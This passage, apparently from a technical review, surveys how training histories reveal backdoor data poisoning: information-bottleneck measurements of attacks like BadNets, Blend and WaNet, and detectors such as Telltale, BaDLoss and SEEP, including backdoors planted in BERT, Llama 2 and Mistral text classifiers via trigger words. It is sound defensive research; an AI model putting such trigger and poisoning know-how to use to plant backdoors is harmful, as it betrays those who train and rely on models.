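Here $x^t$ is the input's representation at epoch $t$, and $N_k(x^t)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the training samples. They used $k$ from 10 to 20. A value of 1 means the neighbours are all the same, and 0 means they are all different. For a mislabelled or dirty-label sample, the neighbours' labels also show whether the sample is still among pictures it resembles or has joined those that share its label. The weakness is that rankings discard distance, a flaw that Le and colleagues fixed in the depth-based detector TED.

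A similarity matrix keeps more of this information. If $H_t$ is a matrix with one row of features per sample, then $H_t H_t^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of samples. Rotating the features by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ has no effect, because

$$(H_t Q)(H_t Q)^{\top} = H_t Q Q^{\top} H_t^{\top} = H_t H_t^{\top}$$

Each row then gives one input's similarity to all the others, and the defender can follow that row across checkpoints. Researchers often compare two such matrices with a single similarity score, but that score summarizes the whole dataset and can hide a small poisoned group.

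Another option is to undo the rotation before comparing coordinates. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimises $\|H_t Q - H_{t+1}\|_F$, the square root of the summed squared differences. If the singular value decomposition of $H_t^{\top} H_{t+1}$ is $U S V^{\top}$, the solution is $Q = U V^{\top}$. An input's remaining movement is the part that the shared rotation doesn't explain. Like the class centres, $Q$ is best computed from trusted samples, since a large poisoned group would influence it.

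Storage is usually manageable for the last hidden layer, at about 10 GB for 50,000 samples with 512 numbers each over 100 epochs. Keeping only the distances to ten class centres takes 0.2 GB. A full similarity matrix for 50,000 samples takes 10 GB per checkpoint, so it is more practical to compare each sample with a reference set of perhaps 1,000 others. Early layers also take a lot of storage. The first layer of a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10 produces 65,536 numbers per picture (64 maps of 32 by 32), and saving them for 100 epochs would take about 1.3 TB.

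### How much information the features carry

An alternative is to measure how much information a group's features contain, which doesn't require matching coordinates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for six attacks in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. Of these studies, it gives the most detail on what happens to hidden features during backdoor training, although it describes groups of samples rather than individual samples.

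They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t) \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

Here $X$ is the picture and $T$ is its representation at the last hidden layer. (For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum.) $I(X;T)$ is high when every picture in a group has a clearly different representation, and close to zero when they all have nearly the same one.

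The second quantity is $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, the information that the representation carries about the network's predicted probabilities. Such studies normally use the true label, but Liu and colleagues measured each class separately, and the label is constant within a class, so the information about it would always be zero. They interpret a high $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ as a sign that the network is confident about its predictions.

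The first quantity, $I(X;T)$, would also be useless in an ordinary network. The network always gives the same picture the same representation, and even a microscopic difference between representations is enough to tell two pictures apart, so for $n$ distinct pictures $I(X;T)$ would stay at $\log n$ however the weights changed. Liu and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the activations, during both training and measurement. Two pictures then count as different only if their representations are far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise.

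Mutual information is difficult to calculate directly for vectors of 512 numbers, so Liu and colleagues estimated it with InfoNCE, which trains a second, smaller network to tell real pairs, such as a picture and its own representation, from mismatched ones. The more reliably the network does this, the more information the pairs share. On artificial data with a known answer, InfoNCE was more stable and accurate than a rival estimator. In another check, they estimated the mutual information between a trigger's presence and a picture's label. The estimate was 0.1929 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and the true value was 0.1936.

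They trained for 120 epochs without data augmentation and took measurements at selected epochs in four phases:

- **Early learning**, when $I(X;T)$ rises quickly.
- **Transition**, around its peak.
- **Compression**, when the network discards details that it doesn't need and $I(X;T)$ falls.
- **Convergence**, when the values settle.

In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, 10% of the pictures in every class were given a trigger and the target label. This is a high poisoning rate, since 5,000 of the 9,500 pictures with the target label were poisoned.

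The attacks affected $I(X;T)$ very differently. With BadNets, it was higher for the poisoned samples than for the clean classes, and stayed higher after compression. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network encodes both the patch and the picture's original content. With Blend, which mixes a faint image into the whole picture, $I(X;T)$ fell almost to zero, so the network gave all the triggered pictures nearly the same representation. With WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, $I(X;T)$ was similar to that of clean data early on and then fell moderately. In the label-consistent attack, the poisoned samples ended with lower $I(X;T)$ than the clean ones.

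The attacks also differed in plots of the hidden features. BadNets samples quickly formed a separate cluster, which later split into smaller ones. Blend samples formed a compact cluster away from the target class. WaNet samples were mixed in with clean ones at first and separated later. Label-consistent samples were scattered at first and gradually merged into the target class. A detector that relies on poisoned samples forming a tight cluster early would therefore suit Blend but could miss the label-consistent attack.

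To summarise how closely each attack resembled clean training, Liu and colleagues calculated a stealth score. They took the difference between the target class and the average clean class on each of the two quantities and averaged it over the phases and over three sets of samples: the clean part of the target class, the poisoned part and the whole class. A lower score means that the attack blends in better. The results for CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning were:

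| Attack | Trigger | Gap in $I(X;T)$ | Gap in $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch | 0.390 | 0.174 | 0.282 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.326 | 0.473 | 0.400 |
| Blend | Faint image over the whole picture | 0.392 | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Adap-Blend | Adaptive form of blending | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Label-consistent (25% of the target class) | Patch plus small perturbations | 0.593 | 0.463 | 0.528 |
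| FTrojan | Change to the picture's frequencies | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.550 |

BadNets, the easiest trigger for a person to see, had the best score, and FTrojan, which is practically invisible, had the worst. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attack can be obvious to a person and still blend in well inside the network.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because BadNets' lead comes from the gap in predictions. On $I(X;T)$, which compares the picture with its hidden features, WaNet did better than BadNets and Blend was almost level with it. The ranking also varies with the poisoning rate and the dataset. The label-consistent attack had the lowest score on CIFAR-10 when Liu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rates (0.465, against 0.480 for BadNets), and again on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs (0.493 against 0.532).

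Poisoned samples with a good stealth score can still be easy to find. The score compares amounts of information, and two groups can carry the same amount while lying far apart. BadNets samples formed their own cluster in this study. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, activation clustering caught every BadNets sample on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 2.3%.

The study's main limitation is that it does not detect poisoned samples. Liu and colleagues already knew which samples were poisoned and measured them as a group, and mutual information cannot be calculated for a single picture. A defender could calculate it for each class and look for an outlier, but the target class's $I(X;T)$ ended up almost indistinguishable from the other classes' when Liu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1% (or 10% of the target class for the label-consistent attack). The patterns were broadly similar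 on SVHN and with less noise, but changed somewhat with a different network, VGG16, in which BadNets samples were harder to tell from clean ones.

### Plots of individual inputs

Some researchers have plotted the hidden features of individual inputs over the course of training, which is closer to a feature trajectory. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) did this in *MetaPoison* for an attack without a trigger. They made small changes to correctly labelled training pictures so that the network would misclassify one particular test picture, which they left unaltered. In their main example, slightly altered pictures of dogs cause the network to label a chosen bird as a dog.

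In one successful attack with 50 poisoned pictures, the features just before the final layer were plotted at several epochs. The two classes were mixed together at the start. As training went on, they separated, but the target picture moved steadily from its own class to the poisoned class, arriving by epoch 199. The poisoned pictures tended to lie on the side of their class that faced the target's class.

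One axis of the plot runs through the centres of the two classes, and the other comes from the weights of the final layer. Such axes describe an input's position relative to the classes, so they avoid the problem of changing coordinates if they are recalculated for each checkpoint. However, they show only two of the many directions in which the features could move, and the plot covers a single successful run.

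The larger difficulty for a defender is knowing which input to watch. The input that moves dramatically is the target, which isn't in the training set and which only the attacker can identify. Huang and colleagues also trained 72 networks at each of three poisoning levels (none, 0.5% and 5%). The training and validation accuracy curves were indistinguishable across levels. Only the loss on the target picture separated them, and a defender wouldn't normally see that loss. They conclude that training and validation curves cannot reveal this attack. However, these curves are averages over thousands of pictures, and the experiment didn't test whether individual poisoned pictures could be detected from their loss or feature trajectories.

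DeepVisualInsight, a tool built by Yang and colleagues, can follow any chosen input during training. At each epoch, it compresses every picture's 512 features into a point on a two-dimensional map and colours the map by the class the network would predict there. Separate t-SNE plots could place the same cluster in a different position at every epoch, so the tool starts each map from the previous one and penalises changes to it, most strongly when samples have kept the same neighbours.

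Yang and colleagues projected the hidden features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels deliberately changed. Clean samples moved smoothly into the region of their labelled class within the first few epochs. Mislabelled samples stayed in the region of the class they actually resembled until the middle of training or later, and some then moved to the region of their given label. Ren observed the same kind of detour in predictions. These samples had no trigger to help the network learn the wrong labels, so the result doesn't show that backdoor samples would take the same route. In the strong dirty-label attacks that Li and colleagues tested, the loss on poisoned samples fell quickly, which suggests that those samples move much earlier.

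The maps are better for exploring a training run than for measuring distances. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between how many neighbours a training sample kept and how far its point moved was only -0.46, where -1 would be a perfect match. A point can move far on the map when its neighbours have hardly changed, or stay still when many of them have changed. Yang and colleagues showed only selected representative samples, so the experiment gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

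## How is training history turned into a detector of poisoned data?

In most published methods, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records a number for each sample after every epoch, usually its loss. The defender then compresses each sample's series of numbers and compares it with the series from trusted samples or from the rest of the training set. Samples that differ by more than some threshold are discarded, and the defender trains a new network on the remaining data.

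The isolation step in Anti-Backdoor Learning uses little of the training history, taking the 1% of samples with the lowest loss at one early point. Later detectors use more of it. Telltale, by Gao and colleagues, clusters losses from the end of training. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) introduces BaDLoss, which compares early loss trajectories with those of trusted samples. For text classifiers, *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's probabilities to find a few suspects, then looks for other samples with similar hidden features.

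| Detector | Recorded for each sample | Compression | Comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale | Loss, after convergence | Encoder, then Fourier transform | All other samples | Outside the main cluster |
| BaDLoss | Loss, first 30 epochs | None | 250 trusted samples | Most distant 40% |
| SEEP | Probability of the given label, three epochs | One average | All other samples, then neighbours in hidden features | Top 1%, then a density limit |

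None of the three records how features change during training. Only SEEP uses hidden features, and it takes them from the last epoch alone.

### Clustering the losses after convergence

Telltale starts with an ordinary training run and monitors the loss on separate validation data. It treats the network as converged once that loss changes by no more than a small amount over several epochs. It then continues training for a set number of epochs and keeps only the losses from this final stretch, which was epochs 93 to 120 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and epochs 378 to 400 for Narcissus, the clean-label attack that uses 25 poisoned images.

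Telltale detects poisoned samples better when the trajectory leaves out the period in which losses change the most. Compared with using the full trajectory, this raised detection of BadNets samples from 90.2% to 99.9% and lowered the false positive rate from 2.1% to 0.17%. For Narcissus, detection rose from 84% to 96%, and the false positive rate fell from 4.3% to 0.61%.

The next step compresses the remaining losses with an LSTM encoder, a network that processes a sequence one value at a time. Gao and colleagues train the encoder to produce a short vector and, together with it, a decoder to rebuild the series from that vector. They then discard the decoder and keep the vector. Random fluctuations are hard to rebuild from so few numbers, so the compression tends to remove them.

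Telltale then applies a Fourier transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of repeating patterns. For a vector $z$ with $N$ entries, the result is

$$Z_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} z_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

Each $Z_k$ is a complex number whose amplitude gives the strength of the pattern that repeats $k$ times over the sequence, and whose phase gives the pattern's starting point. For example, the sequences $(0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1)$ have the same amplitudes, 0.8 for the constant part and 0.4 for the alternating part, and differ only in phase. Comparing amplitudes therefore groups together sequences that fluctuate in the same way at different times. In Gao and colleagues' plots, amplitude alone separated most of the poisoned samples, and adding phase separated nearly all of them.

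It is less clear why the transform helps. Telltale applies it to the encoder's output, whose entries have no natural order in time, so the result doesn't directly describe how often the loss rises and falls. The transform also adds no information. If the detector used the real and imaginary parts of $Z_k$, all distances between samples would grow by the same factor, $\sqrt{N}$. The benefit must come from the change of scale or the switch to amplitude and phase.

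Removing either the encoder or the transform made detection much worse in a test with 1% poisoning. The detection rate fell to 85% without the encoder and 83% without the transform, while the false positive rate rose to 35% and 40%, respectively. However, the last stage of Telltale relies on a fixed distance, and Gao and colleagues give only one value for it. If they used that value in these tests too, some of the decline may come from the different scale of the data rather than the loss of the step itself.

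That last stage is DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. A sample with enough neighbours within a set radius (here, 4 samples within a distance of 5) becomes part of a cluster's core, and overlapping neighbourhoods merge into one cluster. Samples outside every core sample's radius count as outliers. Telltale should find one large cluster in clean data, and poisoned samples should fall outside it. K-means, the standard choice, is much worse for this purpose because it always returns two clusters, and it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

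Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on images, sound, text and a regression task, in which the network predicts a number rather than a class:

| Data and trigger | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet warping | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
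| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, patch that works on one source class | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blending | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| Spoken commands, a cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits, random noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews, a misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions sorted by type, an added "Do" | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
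| Age from a photograph, a white square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The poisoning rate had little effect on detection. With BadNets on a different network, VGG16, Telltale detected 98.3% of poisoned samples at 0.5% poisoning and 99.5% at 5%, while the false positive rate stayed near 0.2%. Telltale also worked on larger image collections. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, it detected 98.7% of the samples poisoned with a source-specific backdoor, with a false positive rate of 0.75%.

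The regression result shows that recorded losses can be used on tasks without classes. Activation clustering and spectral signatures can't be applied directly to such tasks because they examine one class at a time, but every training task has a loss. Still, this was a single test with an easy trigger. Only about 41 of the 4,113 training photographs were poisoned, yet the backdoor, which made the network predict an age of 50, worked every time.

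Some of the poisoned samples that Telltale misses may do no harm. It missed 67 of the 2,500 WaNet samples, but the network did not assign 40 of those to the attacker's class. The same was true of 9 of the 14 ISSBA samples it missed. Gao and colleagues conclude that the missed samples have no backdoor effect, but the network did assign the other 27 WaNet samples and 5 ISSBA samples to the attacker's class. The tests measured detection rates, not attack success after retraining, so they don't show whether the missed samples could still plant a backdoor.

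In both tests, the network misclassified about 59% of Telltale's false positives, the clean images it wrongly flagged. This suggests that Telltale partly detects images the network has failed to learn, whether or not someone has tampered with them. Telltale also needs a long enough series of losses after convergence, so it doesn't work for networks that train for only a few epochs.

### False positives when poison is rare

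The summary of Gao and colleagues' paper reports a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% across all tests. Both numbers come from the same comparison on Narcissus. Detection was lower on spoken digits, and the false positive rate was higher under adaptive blending, so neither bound holds across all tests.

Even so, the two figures are useful for working out what a defender would find in a set of 50,000 samples:

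| | 500 poisoned samples | 25 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples caught | 478 | 24 |
| Clean samples flagged | 302 | 305 |
| Precision | 61% | 7% |

The number of clean samples flagged hardly changes, because nearly all the data is clean in both cases. With 25 poisoned samples, about 13 of every 14 flagged samples are clean.

This matters little to a defender who only wants a safe model, since losing 305 of 50,000 images should barely affect accuracy, but it is a bigger problem for someone trying to identify the attacker. Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for companies that buy data from many contributors, and warn that false positives could lead a company to treat honest contributors as malicious.

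The company also can't tell from the number of flagged samples whether an attack took place. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, Telltale wrongly flagged 620 of 50,000 images (1.24%), almost twice the 329 it would flag in the Narcissus example above. ASSET, a rival detector built on the assumption that the data contains poison, flagged 37% of the clean images. The company would have to inspect the flagged samples or run a separate test before accusing anyone.

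### Comparing losses with those of trusted samples

BaDLoss allows far more false positives so that it can catch different kinds of poison. Alex and colleagues designed it for datasets that contain several attacks at once, which is plausible when the data comes from the open web, where anyone can contribute.

BaDLoss looks for any unusual loss trajectory instead of assuming that networks learn poison quickly. In the experiments, networks learned some triggers faster than clean data and others more slowly. They learned a blended random pattern slowly at low poisoning rates and quickly at higher ones.

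The defender includes 250 trusted samples in the training set and trains for 30 epochs. After each epoch, the defender runs every training sample through the network and records its loss. Training on several attacks at once can cause sudden spikes, so BaDLoss skips any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average. Each sample then has a loss trajectory $s_i$, with one value for each remaining epoch. Its suspicion score is the average distance to the 50 nearest trusted trajectories:

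$$a_i = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{g \in N_{50}(s_i)} \|s_i - g\|_2$$

Here $N_{50}(s_i)$ is the set of those 50 trajectories. BaDLoss discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a typical trusted sample has losses of $(2.0, 1.2, 0.8)$ over three epochs. A poisoned sample that the network learns quickly, with losses of $(1.0, 0.2, 0.1)$, is a Euclidean distance of 1.58 from it. A poisoned sample that the network learns slowly, with losses of $(2.2, 2.0, 1.6)$, is 1.15 away. A detector that scores samples by this distance could give both high scores, whereas a search for low losses would find only the first. But a difficult clean image could have the same slow trajectory as the second.

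Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into one copy of CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of it, and six into GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, poisoning about 10%. Each attack had its own target class. Networks trained on these sets learned most of the backdoors well and remained highly accurate on clean pictures.

The attacks also influenced one another, which testing them one at a time would not have shown. A single-pixel trigger had a 1% success rate on the road signs when it was the only attack, but 93% when all six were present. Alex and colleagues suggest that another attack's patch, in the same corner of the picture, made the network sensitive to that area.

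After BaDLoss removed the suspect samples, the attacks succeeded much less often:

| | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, BaDLoss | GTSRB, undefended | GTSRB, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 91.8% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Average attack success | 81.1% | 8.0% | 89.2% | 10.3% |
| Patch | 91.6% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended random pattern | 99.3% | 6.2% | 99.7% | 10.3% |
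| Sinusoidal stripes (clean-label) | 45.4% | 33.5% | 49.4% | 1.8% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.9% | 7.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Change to the picture's frequencies | 100.0% | 1.4% | 100.0% | 49.3% |

BaDLoss largely failed to stop one attack on each dataset, the stripes on CIFAR-10 and the frequency trigger on the road signs of GTSRB. It still did far better than the six other defences, which left average attack success rates of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on GTSRB. (Alex and colleagues give slightly higher averages, 64.48% and 84.28%, which include the undefended network.) The Narcissus result is notable because searching for low losses would tend to miss that attack.

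In this comparison, BaDLoss removed 40% of the data, while spectral signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and a third method each removed 15%. Removing more data makes it easier to catch all the poison, so some of BaDLoss's advantage may come from the amount removed rather than from the trajectories.

The allowance also makes precision very low. If 8% of the samples are poisoned and BaDLoss discards 40%, at least four in five of the discarded samples are clean. If only 1% are poisoned, at least 39 in 40 are clean. Accuracy fell accordingly, from 91.9% to 85.1% on average, when Alex and colleagues tested one attack at a time on CIFAR-10.

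BaDLoss also did worse on the road signs when it faced one attack at a time. Average attack success was 32.7%, compared with 9.7% for Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished network. The blended random pattern still worked on 67% of pictures, and the stripes on 61%, slightly more than with no defence. This may be partly because Alex and colleagues tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and applied them to the road signs without changing the settings. That is a fairer test of how a method would perform on new data, where the defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for.

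Alex and colleagues point out that BaDLoss may discard too many samples from small classes, because the network has few examples to learn from and their loss trajectories can be unstable. The method will also work poorly when a trigger and poisoning rate produce a loss trajectory close to that of clean data. They expect it to work much worse in contrastive learning, a form of training without labels, because poisoned and clean samples behave more alike there.

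### Finding a few suspects, then their neighbours

SEEP, by contrast, uses training history only to identify a few samples, called seeds, that are very likely to be poisoned. It then finds the rest by their hidden features.

He and colleagues fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, on the suspect text for three epochs. After each epoch $e$, they record the probability $p_{e,i}$ that the network gives to sample $i$'s label, and calculate

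$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p_{e,i}}$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs. The 1% of samples with the highest $\mu_i$ become the seeds.

The fraction magnifies small differences between probabilities close to 1. A sample with probabilities of 0.90, 0.999 and 0.999 scores 670, while one with 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98 scores 44, even though the second sample has a higher average probability. When SEEP used plain average probabilities instead, clean samples ended up among the seeds, and SEEP flagged their neighbours too. In one test on QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, it flagged 88% of the clean samples this way, compared with 0.5% using the formula above.

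When the network has learned a sample well, $p$ is near 1 and the loss, $-\log p$, is close to $1 - p$, so the score is roughly the average of $1/\text{loss}$ across epochs. SEEP therefore makes the same assumption as Anti-Backdoor Learning, that the network becomes unusually confident about poisoned samples. Because an average ignores the order of the epochs, SEEP uses only a small part of the information in the training history.

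The second stage takes the representation of every training sample at the last hidden layer after the final epoch. It adds each seed's five nearest neighbours to the suspects, then the neighbours of those samples, and so on. It estimates the density of the seeds across the feature space and stops the search when the average density at the newly added points falls below a fixed limit of $10^{-8}$.

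He and colleagues tested four attacks on each of four text datasets. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and synonyms chosen by a trained model (an attack called LWS). With 20% of the data poisoned, the averages over the four attacks were:

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, after SEEP | Attack success, clean training |
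|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

The last column is for a network trained without poisoned data. It is above zero because the network's mistakes sometimes match the attacker's target by chance. This explains most of the apparently poor result on OLID, where even a clean network outputs the attacker's target 43% of the time.

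SEEP's false positive rates are high compared with Telltale's. In the worst case, the fixed-sentence attack on AG News, it flagged 23% of the clean articles, or nearly 20,000. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so the remaining articles were enough to train a good classifier.

He and colleagues also tested how much the first stage achieves by itself. They discarded the samples with the highest $\mu_i$, removing the same number as the full method:

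| Attack | Dataset | Attack success, training history only | Attack success, full SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | SST-2 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Fixed sentence | QNLI | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Synonyms (LWS) | SST-2 | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| Synonyms (LWS) | QNLI | 48.8% | 15.6% |

Training history was enough to detect the poisoned samples that used the fixed sentence, but not those that used synonyms. He and colleagues think that the network needs longer to connect the synonyms with the attacker's label, so many of those samples don't stand out within only three epochs. However, they lie close together in the final hidden features, so the second stage can find them from a few seeds. This is direct evidence that hidden features can contain useful information missing from a summary of the network's outputs, although it comes from features at the end of training rather than from how they changed during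 training.

SEEP doesn't need trusted data, and it still helped at low poisoning rates. With 1% of SST-2 poisoned by the synonym attack, it reduced attack success from 84% to 26%. It also worked with larger language models, reducing attack success on SST-2 to 18% with Llama 2 and 17% with Mistral, which have 7 billion parameters each.

Much rarer poison would cause problems, because the method always takes 1% of the samples as seeds. SST-2 has 67,349 training samples, so there are about 673 seeds. At Narcissus's poisoning rate of 0.05%, only 34 samples would be poisoned, so at least 95% of the seeds would be clean, and the search would spread to the clean seeds' neighbours. A smaller seed fraction might help, but the defender would have to know the poison was that rare.

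### Following each sample's effect on the weights

A detector can record how each sample changes the network's weights instead of using losses or probabilities, which measure how well the network fits the sample. In ordinary gradient descent, each weight update is the sum of one contribution from each sample in the batch.

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) finds clean-label backdoors by tracking how individual samples affect the weight updates during training. It traces the poisoning to specific samples and flags the riskiest ones for rejection. The idea comes from dynamic taint tracking, a computer-security technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a running program.

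This approach suits clean-label attacks because a correctly labelled sample can still push the weights towards recognising a trigger. Gradients can also reveal differences that a loss may not, such as the agreement among poisoned samples that *BackdoorBench* measured.

Recording gradients takes much more storage than recording losses. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing every sample's full gradient for 50,000 images over 100 epochs would take roughly 220 terabytes. A practical system has to compress the gradients or record only some of them. Adding up a sample's recorded contributions also wouldn't give its total effect, because each update changes the gradients of all the samples that come after it.

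An earlier method, *Poison Forensics* (2021), also groups training samples by their effect on the model's parameters, but it does so to trace a known attack back to the samples that caused it. This problem is easier in one respect, because the defender already has an example of the backdoor at work.

Another approach needs only the network's outputs at two points in training. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) defines memorization discrepancy as the difference between a sample's output under the current network and its output under a checkpoint from $k$ epochs earlier. On average, the gap in discrepancy between poisoned and clean batches widened as $k$ increased. This is probably because the attacker in this setting uses the current network to create the poison, so the poison fits the current weights more closely than the older ones.

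### Detectors that use feature trajectories

No published detector appears to score each training sample by the path of its hidden features across checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues reviewed backdoor defences that use training dynamics in November 2025, they named only two earlier lines of work: Li and colleagues' study of losses, and TED, which they noted does not model change over time. Huang and colleagues and the DeepVisualInsight researchers came closest by plotting individual samples, but neither group turned the plots into a detector.

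The case for such a detector is therefore indirect. Telltale and BaDLoss found useful information in the loss trajectories of individual samples, and SEEP found more in the final hidden features. Neither result shows that tracking how hidden features change during training would add anything.

To build a detector from representations, the defender could record, at each checkpoint, the ratio of a sample's distance from the centre of its labelled class to its distance from the nearest other centre. The defender could then compare these ratios with those of trusted samples, as BaDLoss does with losses. Mislabelled and difficult clean pictures would probably still cause false positives, as they can with existing detectors.

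## Can training history flag inputs the network never saw?

A defender who kept the checkpoints from training can construct a trajectory for an input that wasn't in the training data by running the input through each checkpoint. *From Pixels to Trajectory* collects the losses of suspected adversarial examples this way.

Replaying an input through 50 checkpoints takes about 50 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, because each checkpoint needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network. The defender also has to store 50 sets of weights, which take up 2.2 GB for a ResNet-18 at 32-bit precision and 700 GB for a language model with 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision. The passes don't depend on one another, so a defender with enough memory to keep all 50 copies loaded can run them in parallel.

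### Distance from a common starting point

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes Feature Space Singularity Distance (FSSD), a detector that avoids the replay. The features of unfamiliar inputs tend to stay near the point where all features start, so FSSD measures how far an input's features lie from that point in the finished network.

It doesn't need the initial checkpoint to find the starting point. It generates images whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1, on the assumption that nothing could be less familiar, and averages their features in the finished network:

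$$F^* = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} F_T(x_s^{\text{noise}}), \qquad \text{FSSD}(x) = \|F_T(x) - F^*\|$$

Here $F_T$ gives the features after training and $S$ is the number of noise images. A small distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

The score is a proxy for the distance between an input's first and last positions, $\|F_T(x) - F_0(x)\|$. The two values are close if the input started near $F^*$ and the noise images hardly moved. FSSD may still work even if the noise images moved. In the linear example with a bias term, every input that shares nothing with the training data drifts from 0 to 0.5. Noise images would drift with them, so an unfamiliar input's distance from $F^*$ would still be zero.

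However, the finished network can't show the path a feature took during training. In the linear example without a bias, the feature of a sample with the weaker trigger rises from 0 to 0.40, then falls to $-1$. It travels 1.80 in total, but FSSD would measure only the distance of 1 between its start and end.

The full detector calculates the distance at every layer and takes a weighted sum. It also changes each input slightly in the direction that increases the distance, because familiar inputs tend to respond more strongly to such changes.

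The 2020 experiments compared FSSD with six other detectors. The simplest of these uses the network's highest class probability, and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The AUROC results were:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Highest class probability | Best of the six rivals | FSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.773 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
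| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Dogs from ImageNet | Other ImageNet pictures | 0.885 | 0.925 | 0.931 |
| Sharp photographs of faces | Blurry photographs of faces | 0.717 | 0.745 | 0.783 |
| Celebrity photographs from the web | Faces captured from video | 0.600 | 0.825 | 0.867 |
| Bacterial genomes from before 2011 | Bacterial genomes from after 2016 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.748 |

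FSSD matched or beat the best competing method in every comparison. Its lead was largest on the harder tasks, but it was still far from reliable on some of them. At a true positive rate of 80%, its false positive rate was 22% on the video captures and 39% on the blurry faces.

Distances in the early layers were similar for dogs and for other ImageNet pictures, which share low-level properties such as texture and colour. The later layers separated them better. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the distances differed at every layer.

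These results probably overstate how well FSSD would do against an unexpected kind of input. The experiments set the layer weights and the size of the input changes using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones from the same pair of datasets as the test. A defender rarely has examples of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up later. (Several of the rivals had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute figures.)

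FSSD's results varied widely in a later comparison, *HAROOD* (2023), which tested ten detectors on radar recordings of people sitting, standing and walking. FSSD's AUROC was the best of the ten for walking (0.986), the second best for standing (0.792) and the worst for sitting (0.145). An AUROC so far below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar recordings usually had larger distances than the familiar ones, the opposite of what FSSD assumes. One possible reason is that the distance depends on an input's magnitude as well as its familiarity, and a person sitting still may produce a faint signal. Several other detectors' results varied just as much.

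FSSD was also slow in these tests, taking 1,278 seconds compared with 91 for the highest class probability and 28 for HAROOD's own detector. Changing the input separately for each layer takes extra passes through the network, so the full version of FSSD can require as much computation as replaying a dozen checkpoints.

More recent detectors for finished networks often measure distance from the familiar classes instead. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, compares an input's features with each class average and allows for how much the features normally vary in each direction. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first scales all feature vectors to the same length, and it was the best method in 30 of 44 comparisons on networks trained for ImageNet-scale tasks. This scaling discards the vectors' original lengths, which FSSD can use because networks often produce short feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs.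 *MM++* (2026) extends the approach by combining features from several layers, but none of these scores uses checkpoints.

### Disagreement between checkpoints

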